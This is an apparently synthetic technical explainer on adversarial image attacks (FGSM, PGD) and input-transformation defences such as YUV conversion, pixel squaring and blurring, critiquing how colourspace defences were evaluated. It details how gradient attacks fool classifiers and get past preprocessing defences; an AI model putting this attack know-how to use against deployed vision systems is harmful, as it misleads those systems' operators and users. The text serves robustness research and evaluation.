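# Input-transformation defences against adversarial images: colourspace conversion, nonlinear preprocessing and why they can look effective

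## Adversarial images, colour representations and what an attacker knows

An image classifier is a program that takes the numbers describing a picture and returns a label, such as "bird" or "stop sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. A person who knows how such a network computes its answer can make it return a wrong label by altering a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image and the alteration an adversarial perturbation.

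An input-transformation defence changes an image before the classifier receives it, for example by blurring it, compressing it or rewriting its colours. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Visible Progress on Adversarial Images and a New Saliency Map*, proposed one of the simplest, which involves training the classifier on images converted from RGB, the usual red-green-blue encoding, to an encoding called YUV. Such defences are appealing because most need little computation, they fit in front of almost any classifier, and if they wipe out small changes, an attacker has to make large ones, which a person might spot. Whether they wipe out small changes depends on the transformation and on how much the attacker knows about it.

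### From a gradient to a perturbation

Training a network uses a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ gives a poor answer for image x with true label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how to adjust them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes this as the same calculation that makes training possible, turned against the network. The pixel gradient has one number for each colour value in the image, positive where raising that value would raise the loss and negative where lowering it would.

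Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method moves every colour value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a single linear unit to show why so crude a step works. The unit outputs w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by w·η, and choosing η = ε·sign(w) makes every term of w·η positive. With n inputs and an average weight of magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.007 shifts the output by about a thousand times the size of a typical weight. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its direction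 is unrelated to the weights, so its terms cancel on average.

Real networks are not linear, and a single step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

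Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any image outside the permitted region around the original x to the nearest image inside it. If no colour value may change by more than ε, the projection is clipping, which sets any value past its limit back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The clustering is good evidence for this conjecture in the networks they tested, which had no preprocessing step, but it does not necessarily carry over to a system whose first step has no useful gradient.

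### Norms, budgets and accuracy

Let δ = x′ − x be the perturbation, with one entry per colour value. Its size can be measured by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute entry, max |δᵢ|, or by its ℓ2 norm, which is its Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²). The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use.

Image files usually store a pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, allows each channel to shift by up to eight levels. A pixel with the values (120, 60, 200) can end up anywhere between (112, 52, 192) and (128, 68, 208), and every other pixel can change by the same amount independently.

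Two changes to an image can have almost the same ℓ2 norm but very different ℓ∞ norms. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. Shifting every value by eight levels gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.73 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is usually impossible to compute, so a reported robust accuracy is only an upper bound on it, and a better attack can lower the reported figure.

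### Colourspaces

A colourspace is a way of writing a colour as numbers. RGB is convenient for screens, but it spreads brightness over all three channels. YUV puts brightness in one channel, called luma (Y), and leaves two colour-difference channels, called chroma (U and V). The teaching note *RGB-YUV Conversion* gives the usual formulas:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

U ≈ 0.492(B − Y)

V ≈ 0.877(R − Y)

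A grey pixel has R = G = B, so both its chroma values are zero. Converting back to RGB is just as easy. For example, R = Y + 1.140V.

YCbCr is the digital relative of YUV and the colourspace of ordinary JPEG files. Ecma International's *JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF)* (2009) defines it with the same luma as YUV, but rescales and shifts the chroma channels so that grey has a chroma value of 128 and every channel fits into 256 levels. The blue-difference channel is Cb = 128 − 0.1687R − 0.3313G + 0.5B. People often use the names YUV and YCbCr interchangeably, which does little harm except when they report perturbation sizes, because the chroma scales differ.

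Image compression separates luma from chroma because human eyes resolve fine detail much better in brightness than in colour. A JPEG encoder can keep luma at full resolution and store one pair of chroma values for each 2 × 2 block of pixels. This cuts the data from three numbers per pixel to one and a half before any other compression, and most viewers see almost no difference. Subsampling raw RGB in the same way would also blur the brightness.

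None of these colourspaces accurately represents the colour differences people see. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) report in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* that distance in RGB correlates only weakly with perceived colour difference, and that YPbPr, a close relative of YCbCr that they also tried, is not perceptually accurate either. CIELUV, which also separates luma from chroma, comes closer because its designers arranged the colours so that the Euclidean distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look.

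### Transformations that keep, lose or randomise information

Let f be the classifier and g the transformation, or preprocessor, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). The attacker still alters the input image x, so the attack budget normally limits the change in x and does not directly limit the change in g(x). If g is smooth, the attacker can differentiate through both g and f. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that this is often enough to circumvent the defence. How much g can do depends first on whether it discards information.

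Some transformations are reversible. Multiplying by a matrix undoes conversion to YUV, and taking the square root undoes squaring if every value lies between 0 and 1. After a reversible transformation, the whole perturbation is still present, expressed in different coordinates.

The conversion is reversible only at full precision, though. Under the JPEG formulas, the RGB colours (100, 100, 100) and (101, 100, 101) both become (100, 128, 128) once the encoder rounds to whole numbers. The formulas map about 16.8 million RGB colours into a region that holds only roughly 4 million whole-number YCbCr colours, so some must merge. The loss is tiny next to a perturbation budget of eight levels, but "we converted to YCbCr" can describe two slightly different operations, one with rounding and one without.

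Lossy transformations map many different images to the same output. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction to 3 bits per colour value, which leaves eight levels instead of 256. If those levels are evenly spaced, they lie about 36 apart, and rounding to them can either erase a perturbation or enlarge it. A value of 110 becomes 109 even if an attacker first changes it by up to 8. A value of 124 also becomes 109, but if an attacker raises it to 132, it rounds to 146 instead, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 37. Blurring is also lossy in practice. Exact arithmetic could usually reverse a Gaussian blur, but the blur weakens fine detail so much that rounding then destroys it.

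Random transformations add a fresh draw each time the system runs. Guo and colleagues tried several:

- cutting 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels out of a 224 × 224 image, enlarging them and averaging the classifier's predictions;
- dropping about half the pixel values at random and rebuilding the smoothest picture consistent with the rest, a method they call total variance minimisation;
- "quilting" a new image out of 5 × 5 patches from a library of a million patches of clean photographs, choosing at random among the ten closest matches.

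All of these also lose information, but they form a separate group because an attacker who knows the program perfectly still can't know which crop or patch it will pick next. Guo and colleagues considered a complex, random, non-differentiable g ideal because it hinders an attacker who knows everything else. However, such a g may only deprive the attack of a useful gradient while the adversarial images still exist. This is called gradient masking.

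### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's weights and the defence. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker knows the distribution, as Athalye and colleagues specify, but not the particular draw. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the weights nor the defence in detail, but can still submit images and study the classifier's outputs. The attacker can also build adversarial images against a substitute network and try them on the target, because images that fool one network often fool others.

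"Grey-box" is used in two senses. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, applies it to any attacker between white-box and black-box, such as one who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. Guo and colleagues use it more narrowly, for an attacker who has the complete classifier f but is unaware of g. The narrower sense matters most for preprocessing defences, because it describes an attacker who builds the perturbation against f alone rather than the full system. A high score in that setting shows that perturbations made for f do not survive g, but it doesn't measure how many perturbations an attacker could find that fool f(g(x)).

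An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat testing against such attackers as the most important part of an evaluation. They consider surviving attackers who are unaware of the defence necessary but "of very limited utility" as evidence. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in security engineering that a system should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep a secret, such as a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. A colour conversion is a poor secret on both counts, because changing it generally means retraining the classifier and an attacker has only a handful of standard colourspaces to try.

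Adaptive evaluations can miss attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose proposers had already attempted such evaluations. No single attack strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, so withstanding a standard attack with standard settings is weak evidence that a new defence is robust.

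### What a security claim has to state

The claim that a defence is "robust to adversarial images" is too vague to test. Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model that states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes precisely enough for an experiment to prove the claim wrong. The threat model includes the norm used to measure those changes. They argue that if a defence is claimed to be robust to changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, adversarial images found under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 are worth publishing but do not disprove the claim, because it was made for a different norm.

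Perturbation sizes are confusing to compare because papers use different units. Eight levels may appear as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. For ℓ2 distances, Athalye and colleagues normalise by the number of pixels, whereas Guo and colleagues divide the length of the perturbation by the length of the image, so their figure depends on brightness. By Guo's method, a uniform shift of eight levels measures 0.04 on a plain light-grey image at level 200 and 0.2 on a dark one at level 40. Goodfellow and colleagues made a network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 0.1, but they had first rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.

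A robustness claim should also state the colourspace in which the perturbation is measured. By the JPEG formulas, raising Cb by eight levels while holding Y and Cr fixed raises blue by about 14 levels and lowers green by almost three. An attacker allowed to change each YCbCr channel by up to eight levels can therefore make changes that would exceed the same limit in RGB.

### Adversarial training as the standard of comparison

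The usual yardstick for any defence is adversarial training, which puts adversarial images into the training itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD finds a damaging δ for each training image, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the damaged image. In an early version on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%; training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. This accuracy is modest, but it held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked the same method at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and measured 47%. NIST lists adversarial training among three classes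 of mitigation that have proved resilient, but warns that it usually lowers clean accuracy and that generating new adversarial images throughout training takes a lot of computation.

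## What converting to YUV or squaring pixels does to a perturbation: the mathematics

Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that converting RGB to YUV is "not destructive to the image" and infer that it does not reduce accuracy. A reversible conversion also preserves the whole perturbation, so any protection has to come from how the network trains on the YUV values or from what a given attack budget means in YUV.

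Hendrycks and Gimpel support the colour conversion with experiments but don't give the algebra, which requires only the chain rule and the published conversion coefficients. They give a short theoretical argument for squaring and blurring that is worth checking line by line.

### A first layer can absorb the conversion

Let x be a pixel's RGB values and u = Ax its converted values, where A is a 3 × 3 matrix of coefficients. (YCbCr also adds 128 to each chroma channel, so there u = Ax + b.) The first layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, the bias. If a network trained on converted images has first-layer weights W′, then

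W′u = W′(Ax) = (W′A)x

An RGB network with first-layer weights W′A and identical later layers therefore gives the same output as the YUV network for every image. Conversely, RGB weights W become WA⁻¹ in the YUV network, with the bias adjusted to account for b. *Correlations Are Ruining Your Gradient Descent* (2024) calls this kind of product an "effective map", the single linear transformation that combines a layer's weights with the input transform.

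The first layer of an image classifier is usually convolutional, which means it slides a small filter across the picture. The filter has one weight per colour channel at each of its positions, and A mixes only the channels of a single pixel, so multiplying each position's weights by A works just as well. At the borders, however, where the filter overhangs the image, the picture is usually padded with zeros. Zero is black in RGB but a strong green in YCbCr with the 128 offset, so the two networks differ slightly there unless the padding is converted too.

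The same classifiers are therefore available in YUV and RGB, so the best achievable robust accuracy is the same in both for a fixed perturbation budget measured in RGB. A YUV network can do better only if training happens to produce a more robust classifier from this shared set.

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) proves a result that seems to contradict this. A reversible map leaves the best possible clean error unchanged but can drastically change the robust error of the best clean classifier. For example, suppose images are spread evenly over all pixel values and the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 1/2. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε can change the classification only of images whose first value is within ε of 1/2, which make up a fraction 2ε of the total. A reversible map then rearranges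 the images so that the label depends on whether the sum of all d values exceeds d/2. The attacker can now push every value in the same direction, which makes the robust error at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). For an image with 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the robust error rises from about 6% to at least 91%, while the clean error stays at zero.

The two results are compatible because Ding and colleagues apply the budget to the rearranged image. An attacker limited to changes of ε in the original image would still succeed on only 6%. Most of the results below on YUV and squaring also depend on whether the budget applies to the original or the transformed image.

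### What the conversion does to a training step

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, and η the learning rate. Training on RGB images changes the weights by −ηGxᵀ. Training on converted images changes W′ by −ηG(Ax)ᵀ = −ηGxᵀAᵀ, so the effective RGB weights W′A change by

−ηGxᵀ(AᵀA)

Training in YUV is the same as training in RGB with every first-layer update multiplied by AᵀA, where A is the RGB-to-YUV conversion matrix. For the YCbCr coefficients, this scales updates by between 0.21 and 0.65, depending on the colour direction. If A were a rotation of the colour axes, AᵀA would be the identity and nothing would change. The starting weights also differ, because weights drawn at random in one colourspace have a different distribution when converted to the other.

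A reversible linear change can have a large effect this way. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) derive the same factor for a linear model and study whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations between pixel values and gives every direction equal variance. When there are more examples than input dimensions, whitening leaves the model's best solution unchanged but alters the path training takes towards it, so a network that stops training early reaches a different solution. On CIFAR-10, their fully connected networks trained on whitened images were still about 20% worse than the others, even with the largest training set they tried.

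Converting three colour channels changes the input much less than whitening thousands of correlated pixel values. Wadia and colleagues also measured accuracy only on clean images, so their experiments give no reason to expect a gain in robustness rather than a loss. The effect also depends on the optimiser. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) reports that K-FAC, which corrects each step using an estimate of the loss function's curvature, is invariant to affine transformations of the input. With matching starting weights, a network trained with K-FAC should therefore learn the same function in either colourspace.

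### What it does to an attack step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the RGB values. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to u is (A⁻¹)ᵀg. An attacker who takes a step of size α along it and converts the result back to RGB gets

x′ = x + αA⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀg = x + α(AᵀA)⁻¹g

so a gradient step in YUV is an RGB step multiplied by (AᵀA)⁻¹, the inverse of the factor in training. The lecture slides *Unconstrained minimization* present the general version: gradient descent after a linear change of variables is steepest descent under a different measure of distance.

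With the YCbCr coefficients, the multiplier is as follows. For α = 1, each column shows how far the three RGB values move when the gradient is 1 in the named channel and 0 in the others.

| | Gradient in red | Gradient in green | Gradient in blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red moves by | 2.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Green moves by | 0.00 | 1.63 | 0.39 |
| Blue moves by | 1.00 | 0.39 | 4.14 |

An RGB attacker with the same α would change only the named channel, by 1. The YCbCr attacker takes larger steps in every channel, the largest in blue, even though the network is no harder to fool.

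Some attacks, including the one Hendrycks and Gimpel used, also add a penalty λ‖u − u₀‖² for moving away from the original. In RGB terms this penalty is λ(x − x₀)ᵀAᵀA(x − x₀), which is 0.21 to 0.65 times the RGB penalty λ‖x − x₀‖² for the same change, so the attacker's larger steps are penalised less.

### The same number means a larger change

When an image is converted back to RGB with Ecma International's coefficients, increasing Y by 1 raises red, green and blue by 1 each. Increasing Cr by 1 raises red by 1.402 and lowers green by 0.714, and increasing Cb by 1 raises blue by 1.772 and lowers green by 0.344.

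If an attacker raises all three YCbCr channels by ε, red rises by 2.402ε and blue by 2.772ε, while green falls by 0.058ε. If ε is eight levels, red gains 19 levels, blue gains 22 and green hardly changes, so a grey pixel turns visibly purple.

The fast gradient sign method can produce this change even when the loss rises equally with red, green and blue, so that the attacker only needs to brighten the pixel. In RGB, the method adds ε to each channel and a grey pixel stays grey. In YCbCr, the gradient components are 3 for Y, 1.43 for Cb and 0.69 for Cr. The method uses only their signs, which are all positive, so it raises all three channels by ε and tints the pixel purple.

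Converting a perturbation from YCbCr to RGB also increases its Euclidean length. Any change of length 1 in YCbCr has a length between 1.24 and 2.18 in RGB. Because of this difference in units, a YCbCr attack should be more conspicuous than an RGB attack with the same numerical step size or distance, even if the two networks compute exactly the same function.

The factors depend on how the channels are scaled. Raising all three channels of plain YUV by ε moves blue by 3.03ε. If U and V are rescaled so that their full possible ranges run from 0 to 1, the factors are the same as for YCbCr. A fair comparison requires either converting both perturbations to RGB before measuring them or choosing budgets that match. Laidlaw and Feizi matched the budgets in their colour attack, allowing changes of 0.1 per channel in RGB but only 0.06 in CIELUV, which they judged to give similar total perturbation.

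*Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020) reports RGB and YCbCr distances that can't safely be compared. For a fast gradient sign attack on the DenseNet121 network with a budget of 0.01, it gives average distances of 0.26 in each RGB channel but 6.40 in luma. Luma is a weighted average of red, green and blue, so in the same units its distance could not exceed the largest of the three. A constant scaling factor doesn't explain the gap either, because at four times the budget the RGB distances rise about fourfold, to roughly 1.01, while the luma distance rises only to 8.10. A linear conversion would have multiplied both by the same amount.

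### Squaring a pixel

Squaring is reversible for values between 0 and 1, but it isn't linear, so its effect on a perturbation depends on the pixel. If an attacker adds δ to a pixel of value x, the squared value changes by

(x + δ)² − x² = 2xδ + δ²

For small δ the first term dominates. Squaring shrinks changes to pixels darker than 0.5 and enlarges changes to brighter ones. An attacker who works on the squared image directly has the reverse problem: to raise the squared value by δ, the original pixel must rise by √(x² + δ) − x. With δ = 8/255, or about 0.031:

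| Pixel value | Change in the square if the pixel rises by 8/255 | Rise in the pixel needed to raise the square by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.007 | +0.103 |
| 0.5 | +0.032 | +0.030 |
| 0.9 | +0.057 | +0.017 |

At a pixel value of 0.1, raising the pixel by eight levels raises its square by less than two. If the budget is eight levels on the squared image, the attacker can raise the original pixel by 26 levels, which is easy to see in a dark area. So squaring can look like a defence under either convention. It shrinks changes in the shadows when the budget applies to the original image, and converting back visibly enlarges them when the budget applies to the squared image.

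### Squared values are roughly amounts of light

The numbers in an ordinary image file aren't proportional to light intensity, because encoders first apply a curve, known as gamma encoding, that spreads out the dark tones. The International Color Consortium's *sRGB* entry defines the curve for the usual RGB encoding. Above a short straight piece near black, an intensity C becomes 1.055·C^(1/2.4) − 0.055. *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet* (Stokes, Anderson and colleagues, 1996), which proposed the encoding, describes the result as a close fit to a plain gamma curve of 2.2, so raising a stored value to the power 2.2 roughly recovers the light intensity.

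Squaring is close to the conversion that turns stored RGB values into light intensities. Stored values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 stand for intensities of 0.010, 0.214 and 0.787, and their squares are 0.010, 0.25 and 0.81. A network given squared RGB values therefore receives something close to a linear measurement of light. This isn't true of chroma, because chroma values are colour differences. When chroma is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, grey sits at 0.5, and squaring leaves small changes around that value about the same size.

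Image formats avoid linear values because 8 bits represent them poorly. Stokes and colleagues calculate that a mid-level grey would be stored as level 46 out of 255, which leaves few levels for everything darker and produces visible contours. Poynton (1998) estimates in *Gamma-encoded samples are good* that gamma-encoded images need about two-thirds as many bits as linear ones for the same apparent quality.

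This matters for a defence that saves squared images in an ordinary 8-bit format. libpng's *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification, Version 1.2* gives the usual rule for storing a value between 0 and 1 in 8 bits, which is to multiply it by 255 and round. A pixel at level v squares to (v/255)², which is stored as v²/255, rounded. Level 11 gives 121/255, which rounds to 0, and level 12 gives 144/255, which rounds to 1, so the 12 darkest levels, 0 to 11, all become black. In total, 256 levels become 192, and all the merging happens in the darker half, where 128 levels become 64.

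If a system stores squared pixel values in 8 bits, an attacker who raises a pixel from level 3 to level 11 achieves nothing, because both squares are rounded to 0. Raising a pixel from 200 to 208 moves the stored square from 157 to 170, so a change of 8 levels becomes 13. The rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which can stall a gradient attack even though bright areas are still vulnerable. Storing the squares in 16 bits prevents the loss of small changes in dark areas, because it keeps all 256 squared levels distinct.

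### The linear-classifier argument for squaring

Hendrycks and Gimpel justify squaring with the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain why small perturbations work. The attacker wants to lower the output wᵀx and can change each pixel by at most a. Without squaring, the attacker chooses εᵢ = −a·sign(wᵢ), which lowers the output by amn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average magnitude.

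If the classifier receives squared pixels instead, a perturbation ε changes its output by

2wᵀ(x ⊙ ε) + wᵀε²

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and ε² squares each entry. From the first term, Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that the attacker now needs εᵢ = −a·sign(xᵢwᵢ). They take this to mean that the perturbation has to "directly dissociate the original image and the weights" rather than just move against the weights, and that it may therefore have to alter the image significantly.

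The formula is right, but the interpretation doesn't follow from it. Pixels are assumed to lie between 0 and 1, so sign(xᵢwᵢ) = sign(wᵢ) for every nonzero pixel, and the attacker uses the same perturbation as before. This is exact for any perturbation budget, because squaring is increasing on this range and lowering a pixel therefore lowers its square. The first term vanishes only for a pixel that is exactly black, and the attacker still has the small second term there.

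The sign of xᵢ would matter if pixel values could be negative, as raw U and V values can. Squaring would then map opposite colour differences to the same number, so a bluish pixel and a yellowish one could become indistinguishable. Hendrycks and Gimpel avoid this by rescaling their YUV channels to run from 0 to 1, which also removes the only case in which their sign rule would differ from the old one.

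To first order, the attack on squared pixels lowers the output by 2a·Σxᵢ|wᵢ|. If the size of the weights is uncorrelated with pixel brightness, this equals 2a·x̄·mn, where x̄ is the average pixel value. At x̄ = 0.5 it is amn, the same as without squaring. The effect would be half as large for a dark image with an average of 0.25, and 50% larger for a bright one with an average of 0.75. The second-order term adds a²·Σwᵢ, which is zero when positive and negative weights balance. So for an image of medium brightness, this argument gives no reason to expect squaring to help.

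### Why training can undo a fixed-weight advantage

Even the advantage on dark images assumes that the classifier has the same weights with and without squaring, but a classifier trained on squared pixels would learn different ones. Suppose two classes differ by Δ at a pixel whose typical value is 0.25. Squaring halves both Δ and any small perturbation at that pixel. To separate the classes as widely as before, training has to double the weight, which also restores the perturbation's full effect.

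A linear classifier can only approximately compensate for squaring, because it has to use the same weight for a pixel whether that pixel is dark or bright. A deep network's early layers can learn an approximate square root, and the rest of the network can then compute what an ordinary network would. Training may not fully learn this, and a penalty on large weights would discourage it, so a squared-pixel network could still differ from an ordinary one. As with YUV, the difference would come from training, and the formula doesn't predict its direction.

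Ding and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 pixels to powers between 0.6 and 1.4 and trained new networks on each version. Clean accuracy barely changed with ordinary training, but robust accuracy varied widely with adversarial training. They got an even larger effect from "saturation", a function that pushes pixel values away from mid-grey towards 0 and 1. At a saturation level of 16, the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks was 92.9%, against 95.0% for the original images, while the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 43.2% to 79.4% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

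These experiments don't show that saturation would give the same gain as a preprocessing step, because the attacks changed the image after it was saturated. Ding and colleagues explicitly distinguish their setting from preprocessing. Under their formula, saturation at level 16 moves a pixel at 0.51 to 0.81 and a pixel at 0.49 to 0.19. To get from one saturated value to the other, an attacker who works on the saturated image has to change the pixel by 0.61, about twenty times the budget, while an attacker who works on the original image needs a change of only 0.02, which is within the budget.

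It is less clear why some versions of a dataset are easier to defend, even when perturbations are measured within each version. Ding and colleagues considered whether saturated pixels leave attackers less room, because values can't go below 0 or above 1, but letting the attack exceed those limits made almost no difference. They also considered the distance between classes. When they rescaled three variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to make that distance equal, robustness still ranged from 91.3% to 98.6%.

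### What blurring weakens

Blurring reduces some perturbations much more than others, which neither YUV conversion nor squaring does. Hendrycks and Gimpel blur with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 0.7 pixels. Along each row, the filter replaces each value with a weighted average, with about 57% of the weight on the pixel itself, 21% on each neighbour and 1% on each pixel two steps away. It then does the same along the columns.

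What survives depends on how quickly the perturbation changes from pixel to pixel. For a perturbation of eight levels up or down, the filter leaves:

- 8 levels if every pixel moves in the same direction;
- 4.4 levels if the direction alternates in stripes two pixels wide;
- 1.4 levels if it alternates in stripes one pixel wide;
- 0.25 levels if it alternates like a chessboard.

Hendrycks and Gimpel say that blurring requires perturbations to "coordinate spatially", and these figures support this. The point also holds more generally for the linear classifier. If B is the blur, the classifier's output is wᵀBx, so its effective weights are Bᵀw, a blurred version of w. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget a can change the output by up to a times the sum of the absolute effective weights. Averaging can't increase that sum, and it reduces it wherever neighbouring weights have opposite signs. With fixed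 weights, blurring therefore weakens the attack, whereas squaring an image of medium brightness does not.

An attacker who knows about the blur may not need a larger budget in practice, because a smooth perturbation, one that changes slowly across the image, passes through the blur at full strength. The budget needed for such a perturbation depends on how sensitive the network is to smooth changes, which the formula for B doesn't determine. Training on blurred images can also restore some of the network's sensitivity to fine detail, since it can learn to amplify what the blur has weakened. This would amplify the attacker's fine detail along with the image's.

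### Squaring, blurring and taking the square root

The preprocessing that Hendrycks and Gimpel finally tested squares the pixels, blurs the squares and takes the square root. They fed the result to a network trained on images without this preprocessing, so retraining could not undo anything there. But the square root undoes most of the squaring. Output pixel i is

gᵢ = √(Σⱼ Bᵢⱼxⱼ²)

where Bᵢⱼ is the weight that the blur gives to pixel j. Differentiating gives the effect on gᵢ of a small change in xⱼ:

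∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ = Bᵢⱼxⱼ/gᵢ

In a smooth part of the picture, xⱼ and gᵢ are almost equal, so the expression reduces to Bᵢⱼ, the effect of an ordinary blur. The factor 2x that made dark pixels less sensitive cancels.

Squaring the pixels, blurring them and taking the square root differs from an ordinary blur mainly at edges, where it gives more influence to the brighter side. For example, at a vertical edge with pixels at 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, an ordinary blur multiplies a small change to the last dark pixel by 0.57 in that pixel's output, and a small change to its bright neighbour by 0.21. With squaring and the square root, these factors are about 0.28 and 0.40. If all the pixels shift by the same small amount, the output at that pixel moves by 0.80 times that amount. This factor is the ratio of the weighted mean to the weighted root mean square, which is never above 1. The combination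 therefore slightly reduces smooth perturbations near strong edges and leaves them at full strength elsewhere.

In black areas, where every pixel under the filter is exactly zero, the gradient formula becomes zero divided by zero, and an attack program that doesn't handle this case may return no usable gradient. Adding a tiny constant under the square root fixes this. Without such a fix, attacks could fail during an evaluation for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness.

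## Experiments by the proposers of colourspace defences

Algebra alone cannot determine whether training on YUV images makes a network more robust, so the question has to be tested by experiment. The proposers of colourspace defences published several such experiments between 2016 and 2024, and most of the results look good. However, the attacks they used were often badly tuned, and in the experiment with the most impressive results, the attacks seem hardly to have worked.

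### A network trained on YUV images

In the first version of their paper, from August 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a 32-layer residual network on YUV images. (Each block of layers in a residual network adds its input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train.) They then ran a targeted attack, which changes an image step by step to make the network give it a chosen wrong label. The attack edited the YUV values directly to minimise the loss for the wrong label plus λ times the squared distance from the original image, with λ = 10⁻⁴ and a step size of 5 × 10⁻³. It stopped once the network gave the wrong label 50% confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel judged from example pictures how visible the perturbations were.

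Pictures like these depend as much on the attack as on the network, because a clumsy attack makes visible changes to an image even when the classifier is fragile. This attack had only a tiny distance penalty. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel report a mean ℓ2 distance of 1.75 for an undefended network. At that distance the penalty is 10⁻⁴ × 1.75², or about 0.0003, while the cross-entropy loss at 50% confidence is 0.69. The attack was therefore close to plain gradient descent with a stopping rule, and almost nothing in it favoured small perturbations over large ones.

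Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack in 2017 that puts much more effort into keeping the perturbation small. As Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe it, the attack uses gradient descent to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

Here ℓ(x′) measures how far the target label's raw score is below the highest score among the other labels. It stops falling once the target leads by a chosen margin κ, so a larger κ produces adversarial images that the network misclassifies more confidently. The attack sets c by binary search, because the label never changes if c is too small, and a c that is too large gives the distance too little weight. In this notation, Hendrycks and Gimpel fixed c at 10,000, but they used a different ℓ.

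On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner needed a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.169 to fool an unprotected residual network, about a tenth of the 1.75 that Hendrycks and Gimpel report. The two experiments were not matched for network, images or stopping rule, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the attack Hendrycks and Gimpel used accounts for much of the 1.75.

An untuned attack looks still worse in YUV, even if the RGB and YUV networks compute the same function, because the same step size and penalty allow larger RGB changes when the attack works in YUV.

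A simple control could measure this effect by attacking two versions of one network with the same settings: the original, trained on RGB images, and a copy with its first layer rewritten to accept YUV values. Since both versions give the same outputs, any difference between the adversarial images must come from the coordinates in which the attack runs. If the control's YUV images looked as bad as those from the network trained on YUV, training on YUV would have contributed nothing.

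Hendrycks and Gimpel did not compare the networks under the same limit on RGB changes or tune the attack separately for each one. Either step would have made the experiment much more informative. They could have attacked both networks in RGB, allowing each colour value to change by at most eight levels, and counted how many images each network still classified correctly. They could also have tried several values of λ and several step sizes on every image and kept the smallest perturbation that fooled the network.

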